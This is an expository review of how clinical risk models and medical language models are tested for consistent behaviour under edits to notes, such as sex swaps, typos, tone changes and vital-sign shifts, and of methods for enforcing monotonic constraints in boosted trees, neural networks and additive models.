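A clinical note can reveal a patient's sex in several places, whereas a table records it in one cell. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 58-year-old woman with bowel cancer who nearly fainted on getting out of bed. Her sex appears in the header, in the summary of her last clinic visit, in a pronoun and in the words "my husband caught me". The altered copy changes all four, so the husband becomes a wife. Leaving him in place would have made the patient a man with a husband, a different change from the one the tester wanted.

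Changing a number in a note can cause a similar problem. A note that gives a heart rate of 89 may also describe the heartbeat as normal. If the tester changes only the number, to 150, the note contradicts itself, and a model whose output stays the same may have relied on the description instead.

Automatic edits can also produce nonsense. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase giving race and sex, with a default age of 45, to the start of exam questions. One altered question introduced a 45-year-old white man and then, in the same sentence, the original patient, a 25-year-old woman.

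Rewording can add meaning that the tester did not intend. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had a language model rewrite the woman's message to sound less certain. The new version suggests low blood pressure as a possible cause, which the original did not mention, and adds that it could be nothing. A more colourful version asks whether she should go to the emergency room. The uncertain versions of messages from an online health forum were also longer, averaging 264 words compared with 164 for the originals.

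Software that scores how similar two sentences are cannot reliably detect when a rewording changes the meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that it may give "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" a high similarity score. They use a model that predicts whether one text follows from another, and keep a rewording only if it follows from the original and the original follows from it. Changing "the patient has crushing chest pain" to "the patient has chest pain" would fail this test, because chest pain is not necessarily crushing. Another language model then reviews the rewordings that pass, and a clinician audits them.

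Testers often ask models yes-or-no questions so that they don't have to compare free-text replies. MedPerturb uses three: can the patient manage at home, should the patient see a clinician, and does the patient need a test, referral or other medical resource? But the answers can depend on how the tester asks. When the researchers put all three questions in one prompt instead of asking them separately, between 11% and 21% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the question.

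### Telling a real effect from chance

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that answers to the same prompt can vary even when the tester sets the model to always pick the most likely candidate, because of differences in how the software and hardware do the calculation.

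Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit for a patient in 90% of runs. Two runs on the same note will then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester who compares one run on the original note with one on a reworded copy would record a violation just as often, even if the rewording had no effect.

The remedy is to run the model on the original note more than once and subtract the disagreement between those runs. The table shows this calculation for three made-up rewordings.

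| Chance of "visit", original note | Chance of "visit", reworded note | Two runs on the original disagree | Original and reworded disagree | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 90% | 70% | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

In the last row, the rewording has a large effect, but the excess is zero because the model was undecided about the original. Running each version many times and comparing the share of "visit" answers would reveal the effect. A specification for a model with random output should therefore concern probabilities:

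−ε ≤ P(visit | reworded note) − P(visit | original note) ≤ ε

Taking the majority answer of three runs also reduces the disagreement due to chance, from 18% to about 5% in the first row. If the software shows the model's probability for each answer, the tester can compare the probabilities directly.

### Similar AUROCs, different use of age

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, ran an early behavioural test on three models built on BERT. These models output probabilities instead of written replies. All three had the same design and learned to predict death in hospital from the same admission notes, but they had processed different text beforehand. Their AUROCs were close, between 0.826 and 0.843.

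The researchers took 9,829 notes and set the patient's age in each to every value from 18 to 89, and then to a label for patients over 90. They averaged the predicted risk at each age, as in a partial dependence plot. Age strongly affected the predicted risk of death in only one model, CORe. It did not affect BioBERT's predictions unless the patient was over 90. PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC, and its predicted risk rose a little after 60 and more after 90.

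The average predicted risk for the same patients was about 12% with BioBERT and 33% with PubMedBERT. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it could not reveal this difference.

All three models also predicted some diagnoses, and small changes in a patient's age produced odd jumps in the predicted risk. For example, the models gave patients aged 73 a higher risk of abnormal heart rhythms than patients aged 74. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models had learned each age as a separate word, without learning that 74 follows 73.

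Changing the patient's sex or ethnicity moved the average predicted risk of death by less than one percentage point. Describing patients as transgender lowered the average in all three models, by up to 1.6 points. The training notes included only seven mentions of transgender patients, and the researchers think the models learned that most of these patients were young. The models could therefore underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient. These figures are averages, so the changes for individual patients could be larger.

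### Do predictions follow the vital signs?

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to eight newer language models: Phi-4, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1-mini, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM. They changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time in the admission notes of 1,001 intensive care patients in Boston, producing 166,731 altered notes.

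The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long the patient would stay in intensive care. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for each answer, which largely avoids random variation between runs. They divided each vital sign into a normal band and bands of increasing severity. They expected the predicted risk of death to rise as a value moved away from normal and fall as it moved back.

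They did this with the full notes and again with short templates that contained only the details under test. These are the averages for the eight models when a vital sign changed:

| | Full notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death moved in the expected direction | 67% | 88% |
| Prediction switched between death and survival | 4% | 22% |

Guessing the direction at random would score about 50%. The researchers suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of one vital sign. A tester who used only templates would therefore overestimate how well the models handle real notes.

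Averages hid many of the violations. When given full notes, five of the eight models passed every check that the average predicted risk of death rose with severity. But in 27% to 35% of individual tests, these five models' predicted risk did not move in the expected direction.

The direction score also doesn't measure the size of the change. Phi-4 had the best score with full notes, 73%, but its probabilities hardly moved. Its prediction switched between death and survival in only 0.9% of tests, so a doctor using it would rarely have noticed any reaction.

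These models were poor at predicting death even with full notes. The eight models were right 62% of the time on average. A model that always predicted survival would have been right 93% of the time, because 7% of the patients died. The results are therefore better evidence of how language models handle numbers in a long note than of how a finished clinical product would behave.

Some of the expectations are also doubtful. The severity bands rank a systolic blood pressure of 125 mmHg as worse than 92, although many intensive care doctors would prefer 125. Blood pressure accounted for 44% of the changes to vital signs. Other altered notes contained impossible vital signs, because the researchers drew heart rates from as low as one beat per minute and could change systolic pressure without changing diastolic. But the templates had the same faults, and the models still met the expectations in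 88% of the template tests, so these faults probably don't explain most of the failures with full notes.

Changing a patient's sex or race altered the predicted length of stay in up to 23% of tests, depending on the model and the group. Where the difference was statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white, Asian and Pacific patients.

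### Typing errors and tone

Patients make typing errors, and software sometimes adds stray spaces when it copies a message. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes affect the medical advice that models give. They made nine kinds of edit to about 200 patient messages and gave them to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The models answered in free text, and a small language model converted each reply into yes-or-no answers to MedPerturb's three questions.

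The researchers ran every message at least three times and subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original message unchanged. The table gives the excess, in percentage points, for five of the edits.

| Edit | Manage at home? | See a clinician? | Test or referral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
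| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

All of these except the 0.3 for extra spaces were statistically significant. The two changes of tone had the largest effects on advice about managing at home, but they were also the most likely to have changed the meaning. Typing errors, extra spaces and capitals add no medical information, so their effects are stronger evidence that the models' output depends on details that should not matter.

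Some of the changes could have harmed patients. Models wrongly told patients to manage at home more often when messages contained colourful language (an increase of 5.9 percentage points) or typing errors (1.8 points). Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for every kind of edit, whether the models read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. Surprisingly, capital letters and a change of sex lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The models may be sensitive to any edit, but the pattern could also come from an unnoticed difference in how the researchers processed the original and altered cases.

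*Medical large language models are easily distracted (2025)* reports that adding irrelevant statements to exam-style questions lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Some statements mentioned an unrelated health condition, and others used a medical word in a non-medical sense.

### Are models better at changing their answers or keeping them?

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested both abilities in six models, using 150 medical exam questions. The models were GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, MedGemma 27B, OpenBioLLM 8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

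The researchers added six combinations of race and sex to each question to test whether the models' answers would stay the same. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This figure is hard to interpret because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed by chance, and the researchers did not subtract those changes. They could have estimated how many there were, since they had run every question ten times. The contradictory ages may also have caused some of the changes.

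The other test checked whether a model could identify what would change its answer. The researchers picked a different answer option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. One question was about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The right answer was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the option they picked was 3,000 units. MedGemma correctly doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg.

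Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model's edit did not change the answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, which was meant to change the most likely biopsy finding but did not.

The models kept their answers in about 80% of tests but found a change that worked in only 25%. Finding a change was much harder, though, because the model had to invent it. The target answer was the first other option on the list, and for some questions there may be no small change that makes that option correct. Language models did all the judging, and no clinician checked their judgments.

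Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to success on this task. The DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of those questions correctly but succeeded in only 10.0% of its attempts to change the answer. MedGemma answered 87.1% correctly and succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts.

DeVisE gives a fairer test of expected changes because the researchers chose the changes. With full notes, the models failed about a third of those tests. The excess changes in the study of typing errors were much smaller, 13 points or less. The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that language models meet expectations of no change more often than expectations of change.

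A model that ignores most of the note will pass nearly every invariance test. Suppose model A changes its advice for 1% of reworded notes and for 2% of notes to which the tester adds a danger sign. Model B changes its advice for 8% of the reworded notes and 60% of the notes with an added danger sign. Model A has fewer invariance violations, but model B is much more likely to help a doctor notice the danger. Testers should therefore run both kinds of test on the same model and report the results together.

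### Do clinicians meet the same expectations?

MedPerturb compares language models with people. It contains 800 clinical contexts, made by altering 200 original cases. Each context has answers from GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, along with three human readings. The 36 human readers, described in the paper as clinicians, were medical students.

No student saw two versions of the same case, so they couldn't recognise the edit, but a difference between versions could reflect a difference between students. The students often disagreed. Their agreement was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

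Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues conclude that changes of sex and tone affected the models more than the students. They measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the altered one. Anyone who nearly always gives the same answer scores low on this measure, even if their answers are stable. A model that answers "no" for 98 of 100 patients, and gives the same answers when the cases are altered, can score at most 0.14 bits. Readers who answer "yes" for half the patients, then change 10% of their "yes" answers and 10% of their "no" answers, are less stable but score 0.53 bits. The comparison is unreliable because the models in MedPerturb very rarely recommended managing at home, so their answers were almost uniform.

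Other figures in the paper suggest that tone had a large effect on the students. For the cancer patients, most students agreed with most models about managing at home in 38% of the original cases but 94% of the colourful versions. Three of the four models almost never recommended managing at home for these patients, so most of the shift must have come from the students. They seem to have recommended it for more than half of the original cases and very few of the colourful ones. If the other rewritten messages also asked about going to the emergency room, the students may have been sensible to change their recommendations.

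The students also changed their answers more than the models did when they read a summary of a simulated conversation with the patient instead of the original case. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often. But in the paper's example, the summary leaves out the patient's age and sex and adds that the patient has no known allergies. Changing an answer because information is missing doesn't violate an invariance expectation, and a model that doesn't change its answer may be wrong.

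The follow-up study *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three physicians who had read the original case. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%, though the physicians' score is inflated if each one's own answer counted towards the majority. On cases with colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, much more than the physicians' did.

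The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. This made it less likely that the edit had changed something medically important. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed on these cases, in percentage points.

| Model | Manage at home? | See a clinician? | Test or referral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
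| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable, so the small change in the physicians' own accuracy, 0.8 points, is not evidence of their stability. Two of the five models often changed their advice when most doctors saw no reason to, while MedGemma was nearly as steady as the doctors on two of the three questions. MedGemma was the steadiest model but also the least accurate on the original cases, so a hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

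Edits made models recommend less care in the study of typing errors, but made models more likely to recommend unnecessary care in the follow-up. The studies used different models and asked them questions in different ways, so a tester shouldn't assume that a new model will err in the same direction as an older one.

### Do these results apply to current models?

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and none of the clinical studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The violation rates are therefore weak evidence of what a hospital would find if it tested a current model.

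Some results suggest that newer models still have this problem. In the study by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which date from around the start of 2026, had answer-change rates of 48.7% and 31.3%, no better than the 30.7% for the older GPT-4o mini. The six models' rates average 36%, well above the 20.3% for all comparisons, so they must have been calculated differently and are useful only for comparing the models with each other. *Brittlebench (2026)* reports that leading commercial models were also sensitive to small changes in wording, though it used general multiple-choice tests instead of clinical notes.

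Medical training does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer when a question is reworded. Alkaeed and colleagues compared 16 general and medical models using reworded exam questions, and the medical models were sometimes more stable than the general ones and sometimes less. A model's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answer would change.

### What sampling can show when proof is impossible

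Formal verification needs a precise description of every input that the specification covers. For a risk score, that description can be a list of ranges, but nobody has a formula for "every rewording that keeps the meaning". Even a narrow definition of the allowed changes covers too many notes to check one by one. If each word in a 150-word note could appear either correctly or with one particular typing error, the note would have 2¹⁵⁰ possible versions, a number with 46 digits.

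Language models are also too large for current solvers, and hospitals use many of them through an outside company's service, without access to the weights a solver would need.

If a model's output varies randomly, one run on each version of a note isn't enough to establish a counterexample. The model might recommend admission for the original note and not for the reworded one by chance. But suppose the tester runs each version 20 times, and the model recommends admission 19 times for the original and 8 times for the reworded note. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the pair is a counterexample.

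Testers can also use sampling to estimate how common such violations are. They could reword a random sample of last year's notes from one hospital by a stated method, and find that the model's advice about admission changed for 4% more patients than on a repeat run. The estimate applies to similar notes, the same method of rewording and the same version of the model. It does not rule out a rewording that would change the advice for many more patients.

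The result also depends on how many rewordings the tester tries for each patient. If each rewording has an independent 3% chance of changing the advice, then 26% of patients will have at least one change in ten rewordings. Those patients could have received different advice if someone had written their note differently. Alkaeed and colleagues, who generated ten candidate rewordings of each question, recommend reporting the worst case for each question as well as the average. Repeat runs of the original are essential here too, because random variation will produce some changes over ten tries even if the wording has no effect.

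An estimate can go out of date even if the hospital changes nothing, because the company that runs the model may update it. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the temperature or the documents the model can look up. They also advise keeping the raw replies so that a tester can compare the new and old versions on the same notes.

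## Can a model be made to meet an expectation, and at what cost?

A developer who finds violations can retrain the model under a rule that prevents them, edit it by hand, correct its outputs, or keep them within limits taken from a trusted model. Retraining under such a rule is easy for tree-based models. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular programs for building them, offer monotonic constraints, as *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) notes in a comparison of credit risk models.

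### How a boosted tree model keeps risk from falling

A monotonic constraint is a rule that the software applies during training to enforce monotonicity for chosen inputs. According to XGBoost's guide, *Monotonic Constraints*, the developer only has to add one setting. It lists a value for each input: 1 if increasing the input must never lower the prediction, −1 if increasing it must never raise the prediction, and 0 for no constraint.

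Each of the small trees that a boosted model adds up divides patients into groups through a series of splits, such as "is lactate below 4 mmol/L?", and gives each final group a score. If lactate must never lower the risk, the software builds each tree like this:

1. It considers a split on lactate and calculates the best score for each side.
2. If the low-lactate side would get the higher score, it rejects the split, however well it fits the data. *RUMBoost* (2024), which applies boosted trees to people's choices, describes this check.
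3. Suppose the scores are 5 for low lactate and 10 for high lactate. The software accepts the split and takes the midpoint, 7.5, as a ceiling for every group on the low side and a floor for every group on the high side.
4. Later splits on either side must stay within these limits, whichever input they use. If splitting the low-lactate side by age would give older patients a score of 12, the software reduces it to 7.5.

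The example with 5, 10 and 7.5 comes from the test code of scikit-learn, another machine learning library. The test code also includes an explanation of why step 2 is not enough. Without the ceiling, an older patient with a low lactate would score 12, and the score could drop to 10 if the patient's lactate rose.

The guarantee follows from these limits. Any two records that differ only in lactate follow the same path down a tree until a split on lactate separates them. If no split does, they get the same score. After that split, the record with the lower lactate can score at most 7.5 and the other at least 7.5. The same argument holds for every tree, so it holds for their sum, as *DISSOLVR* (2026) points out for a boosted model of how well chemicals dissolve. Turning the total score into a probability preserves the order. None of these steps depends on which patients were in the training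 data, so the guarantee covers every possible record, and the developer doesn't need a solver or a plausible domain.

However, the guarantee applies only when all other inputs stay the same. It also requires ordered values, so a developer has to code tumour stages as numbers, and it does not cover a change from a known value to a missing one. Scikit-learn does not support constraints for models that choose among more than two classes, such as several possible diagnoses. Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in two constrained LightGBM models, possibly because of software bugs.

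Developers already use such constraints in clinical models. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a model in which higher creatinine can't lower the predicted risk and higher urine output can't raise it. *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose* also restricts which inputs may interact. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* applies the constraint to a points table, where each range must get at least as many points as the next-milder one, and a clinician can check this by reading the table.

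### Crude limits cost some accuracy

The midpoint rule is stricter than it needs to be. The following clinical example is adapted from *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020). Suppose a tree gives a score of 0.3 for low lactate and 0.6 for high lactate, then splits the high-lactate patients by age into 0.5 for younger and 0.8 for older ones. Suppose also that the right score for older patients with low lactate is 0.7. The midpoint rule caps that score at 0.45, even though 0.7 would meet the expectation because it is below the 0.8 for older patients with high lactate.

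Auguste and colleagues developed a slower method that compares only the groups that could conflict. It allows 0.7, and a faster compromise allows 0.5. Compared with LightGBM's method at the time, their best method reduced error on census data by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the best point. Later trees can correct much of an earlier tree's error.

Constraints can also leave too few acceptable splits, which can keep the trees shallow. If this happens, the XGBoost documentation advises developers to let the software consider more cut-off values for each input.

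### Constraints cost no accuracy in prostate cancer

The prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues is the largest clinical test in this literature of how much constraints reduce a model's performance. Its 85,432 patients were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy, and 74.9% were alive ten years after treatment.

To choose which inputs to constrain, the researchers surveyed five clinicians. For each input, they asked whether an increase would always raise or always lower the chance of survival if nothing else changed. They kept the inputs on which a majority agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. Nine inputs remained, all expected to lower the chance of survival as they increase: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the blood marker PSA, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look. A majority of five can be as few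 as three, so this standard is looser than near-unanimity.

The researchers then trained XGBoost models with and without the nine constraints. With the full training set of 68,345 patients, both versions had an AUROC of 0.77. The unconstrained model's average predictions were erratic for PSA, cell grade and stage, even at values that many patients had. The constrained model's predictions moved only in the expected direction.

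To see whether this depended on the amount of data, they repeated the comparison with 18 smaller training sets, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. They tested every model on the same 17,087 patients. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 or 200 training patients, which makes sense because the constraints rule out some of the chance patterns that a flexible model picks up from so few patients. From 300 patients upwards, the two versions performed equally well.

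More data brought the two versions' predictions closer together, but the gap eventually levelled off instead of disappearing. The researchers acknowledge that some of the remaining gap may be random variation, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect it to last. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) consider data with a systematic error, such as outcomes that are recorded wrongly more often for some kinds of patient. If the error follows a more complicated pattern than the true relationship, a large model can fit the error but a small one can't, and adding records with the same error doesn't help. They prove this for a simplified kind of neural network, under assumptions that real hospital data may not meet.

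### Reversed constraints did harm

Vallon and colleagues also reversed all nine constraints to check whether the models were flexible enough to stay equally accurate under any constraint, sensible or not. With the constraints reversed, a higher stage or older age could never lower predicted survival. Accuracy was significantly worse at every sample size.

This shows that the data broadly supported the clinicians' directions. But the researchers reversed all nine constraints at once, including one on age, a strong predictor of ten-year survival, so accuracy might not reveal a single wrong constraint. In the bladder cancer model, the constraints on stage and carcinoma in situ contradicted the trial data, yet the AUROC did not fall.

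Constraints can also make a model less accurate. Overman and colleagues predicted the output of a power station, which engineers expect to fall as the exhaust vacuum, a pressure reading, rises. Imposing this relationship during training raised the mean squared error by 59%, from 10.19 to 16.21. Without the constraint, the model's predictions had moved the wrong way in 75% of tests, so the expectation conflicted with most of what the model had learned. A developer can't assume from the prostate cancer result that another constraint will leave accuracy intact.

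### Could clinicians tell the two models apart?

Developers improve language models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians could give the same kind of feedback on risk models. They chose nine pairs of models from those whose SHAP explanations differed most. The two models in each pair were trained on the same 400 patients, one with constraints and one without.

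Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw two bar charts in random order, one for each model, showing the five inputs with the largest SHAP contributions. They chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed.

Overall, clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about what chance would give. But they chose it more often for patients whose two explanations were further apart, measured as the sum of the differences between the two models' contributions. Each extra unit of distance raised the log-odds of choosing the constrained model by 0.29 (p = 0.031), which multiplies the odds by about 1.34. An increase of one unit would, for example, raise the share choosing it from 48% to about 55%. The average distance was around five.

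The researchers call this first evidence that such feedback is feasible, which is fair if it is read as initial evidence only. With a standard error of 0.137, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 76% per unit. Only one clinician saw each patient, so the study can't show whether two clinicians would agree about the same patient. The analysis allowed for differences between the nine pairs of models but not between the six clinicians, so one or two clinicians with strong preferences could have produced much of the trend.

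The charts were also a poor way to show what the constraints had changed, because SHAP contributions don't show whether predicted survival would fall if the stage rose. Clinicians may have been judging whether the five listed inputs looked important. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether they would prefer the constrained model if they could see how each model responds to worsening disease.

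### Correcting a model after training

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it. Overman and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the model's predictions and a set of records for calibration. It replaces each prediction with a range and widens the ranges until they are consistent with the expected order.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30% for a patient at stage 3 and 26% for the same patient at stage 4. With a margin of one point either way, the ranges are 29–31% and 25–27%. Every figure in the second range is lower than every figure in the first, so the risk falls whichever figures are chosen, and the pair fails. With a margin of two points, the ranges are 28–32% and 24–28%, and the pair passes because both risks could be 28%.

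The method, called conformal risk control, picks margins that keep the expected failure rate for a new case below a limit the user sets. The researchers also prove more broadly that some function probably has the right direction throughout and stays inside the ranges for nearly all cases. For example, if the limit is 5% and the test catches a seriously inadequate set of ranges half the time, the chance of getting such a set is at most 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

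They tried it on the power station data, where it was more accurate than the constrained model:

| Model | Mean squared error | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10.19 | 75% |
| Corrected, limit of 10% | 10.47 | 10% |
| Corrected, limit of 5% | 11.42 | 5% |
| Corrected, limit of 1% | 14.46 | 1% |
| Constrained in training | 16.21 | 0% |

The comparison makes the correction look better than it is, because the corrected models' failure rates describe the ranges, while their errors describe single figures that the researchers derived from those ranges by a simple formula. A clinician who reads only the single figure does not get the guarantee. Even with the range, the clinician knows only that a consistent set of risks exists somewhere inside it, not which risk is this patient's. The guarantee is also an average over cases like those used for calibration, so it may not hold for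 an unusual group of patients.

### Keeping a network within a trusted model's limits

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, use a simple trusted model to constrain a neural network. In one example, the artificial pancreas, the trusted model is a weighted sum of past glucose, insulin and meals in which insulin can only lower the prediction.

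They divide the possible inputs into up to 2,000 small regions and sample the trusted model's lowest and highest predictions in each. The network then chooses a point between those two limits:

prediction = lower limit + s × (upper limit − lower limit)

Here s is the network's output, constrained to lie between 0 and 1. If the trusted model's predictions in a region run from 110 to 130 mg/dL and s is 0.75, the prediction is 125 mg/dL. The prediction in that region stays between 110 and 130 mg/dL whatever the network has learned.

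To test the result, Sridhar and colleagues raised the insulin dose in simulated records and measured how far the predicted glucose wrongly rose.

| Network | Largest wrong rise | Average wrong rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Penalty for violations during training | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Limits from 1,000 regions | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Limits from 2,000 regions | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

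All of them had similar accuracy. The penalty hardly helped, much as penalties left most of the AI Clinician's unsafe recommendations in place. The limits helped a lot but did not remove every violation, because a prediction can still move the wrong way within a region's limits. The method guarantees that the network stays close to the trusted model. Restricting the signs of a network's weights, as Kushner and colleagues did, prevents wrong-way movement completely. But limits can enforce knowledge that has no simple direction, provided someone has a trusted model of it. Any mistake in the trusted model then limits the network too.

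### Editing a readable model by hand

With a generalized additive model, a clinician can look at the curve for one input and redraw the part that seems wrong. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes physicians doing this with a tool called GAM Changer.

One model predicted which of 26,564 children in a hospital's records needed treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. A physician flattened the dip, fearing that a child could die if the model didn't raise an alert. The physician also edited the risk curve for breathing rates above normal for the child's age, so that risk never fell as breathing got faster. The edited curve kept a plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't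 have sepsis.

For changes like this, the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose the scores in four successive ranges are 10, 20, 14 and 30, with 100 patients in the second range and 200 in the third. The method replaces the 20 and the 14 with their weighted average, 16, and leaves the 10 and the 30 unchanged.

The physicians also edited the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues. They removed the effect of asthma. Predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, so they raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This second edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two extra errors among the 5,000 patients used for checking, only 28 of whom were in the affected age range. A drop this small is almost no evidence of whether the edit was right for people over 100. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately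 women, which an overall score would not have revealed.

The results of hand editing depend on who does it. When Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model, five thought an odd-looking part of one curve made sense, but two of those five changed it anyway, for different reasons. The tool records every edit, lets users undo it and shows its effect on subgroups, but the researchers acknowledge that none of this stops someone from making a harmful change. Some edits also reflect values, such as which errors a doctor considers worse. The sepsis physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, while a doctor screening for prostate cancer might prefer the opposite.

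### A related input can undo a constraint

In *Monotone models*, a public discussion on the software site GitHub, users disagreed about whether to constrain a model during training or edit it afterward. Garve, who started the discussion, and several others wanted constraints in training, since the rest of the model can then adapt and stay accurate. Caruana, who helps develop the software under discussion, replied that this adaptation is the problem, because if two inputs carry the same information and the developer constrains only one, the model can use the other to restore the pattern the constraint was meant to remove.

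Suppose a model uses both tumour stage and a stage group that usually rises with it, and that treatment has made advanced disease look ten points safer in the data. The developer constrains only tumour stage, so that predicted risk can't fall as it rises. The model can still give tumour stage no effect and subtract the ten points through the stage group. A test that changes tumour stage alone then finds no violations, but when a real patient's disease advances, both inputs change and the predicted risk falls by ten points.

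Vallon and colleagues avoided this problem by constraining all four measures of stage, and Abbas and colleagues avoided it by removing composite inputs. Other inputs, particularly those that record treatment, can still carry part of the pattern. A tester can check for this by worsening all the related inputs together.

The software's developers later added support for constraints during training, but they still almost always recommend editing the model afterwards, except in exploratory work or when the user is certain that the true relationship runs in one direction, as in some physical systems. Editing leaves the other curves unchanged, so the removed effect can't shift into them, though any part of it that they already contained remains. If the model also includes pairs of interacting inputs, correcting a single curve may not make the whole model monotone.

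### A constraint can enforce a mistake

If the belief behind a constraint is wrong, the constrained model will be wrong too. For example, a developer who forgets that low body temperature is also dangerous might require that the predicted risk of death never fall as temperature rises. The model could then never assign a hypothermic patient a higher risk than an otherwise identical patient with a normal temperature.

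| Temperature | Patients | True risk | Closest risk the constraint allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20% | 8.7% |
| Normal | 800 | 8% | 8.7% |
| High | 150 | 25% | 25% |

The constraint forces the model to treat low and normal temperatures alike, so it predicts less than half the true risk for the 50 patients with a low temperature. Its predictions for the other 950 patients hardly change. A monotonicity test would find no violations, because it is based on the same mistaken belief as the constraint.

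The developer can find such mistakes by training an unconstrained model as well and comparing the two curves. Where the curves differ, the data do not fit the expectation, and someone has to work out why before choosing which curve to trust. In this example, the unconstrained curve would show the higher risk at low temperatures, and a clinician would recognise it as real. In the pneumonia data, the unconstrained model would show a lower risk for patients with asthma, which a clinician should reject.

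## Which expectations are practical to check?

Running a behavioural check is usually the quickest part of the work. Abbas and colleagues estimate that testing the bladder cancer model and retraining it with constraints takes an afternoon. But European committees had already decided whether each input should raise or lower the risk, and explaining the failures takes much longer.

### Five costs

Expectations are easiest to agree on when they follow from logic. For example, 30-day mortality cannot exceed 90-day mortality, so there is no need to survey clinicians about it. Maximum doses and the directions of effects in published risk tables are also easy to agree on, because a tester can copy them. Limits on sudden changes in predicted risk are harder, because there is no guideline for how much the risk may change when lactate rises by 0.2 mmol/L. Clinicians may never agree on what to expect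 for sex, race and body weight.

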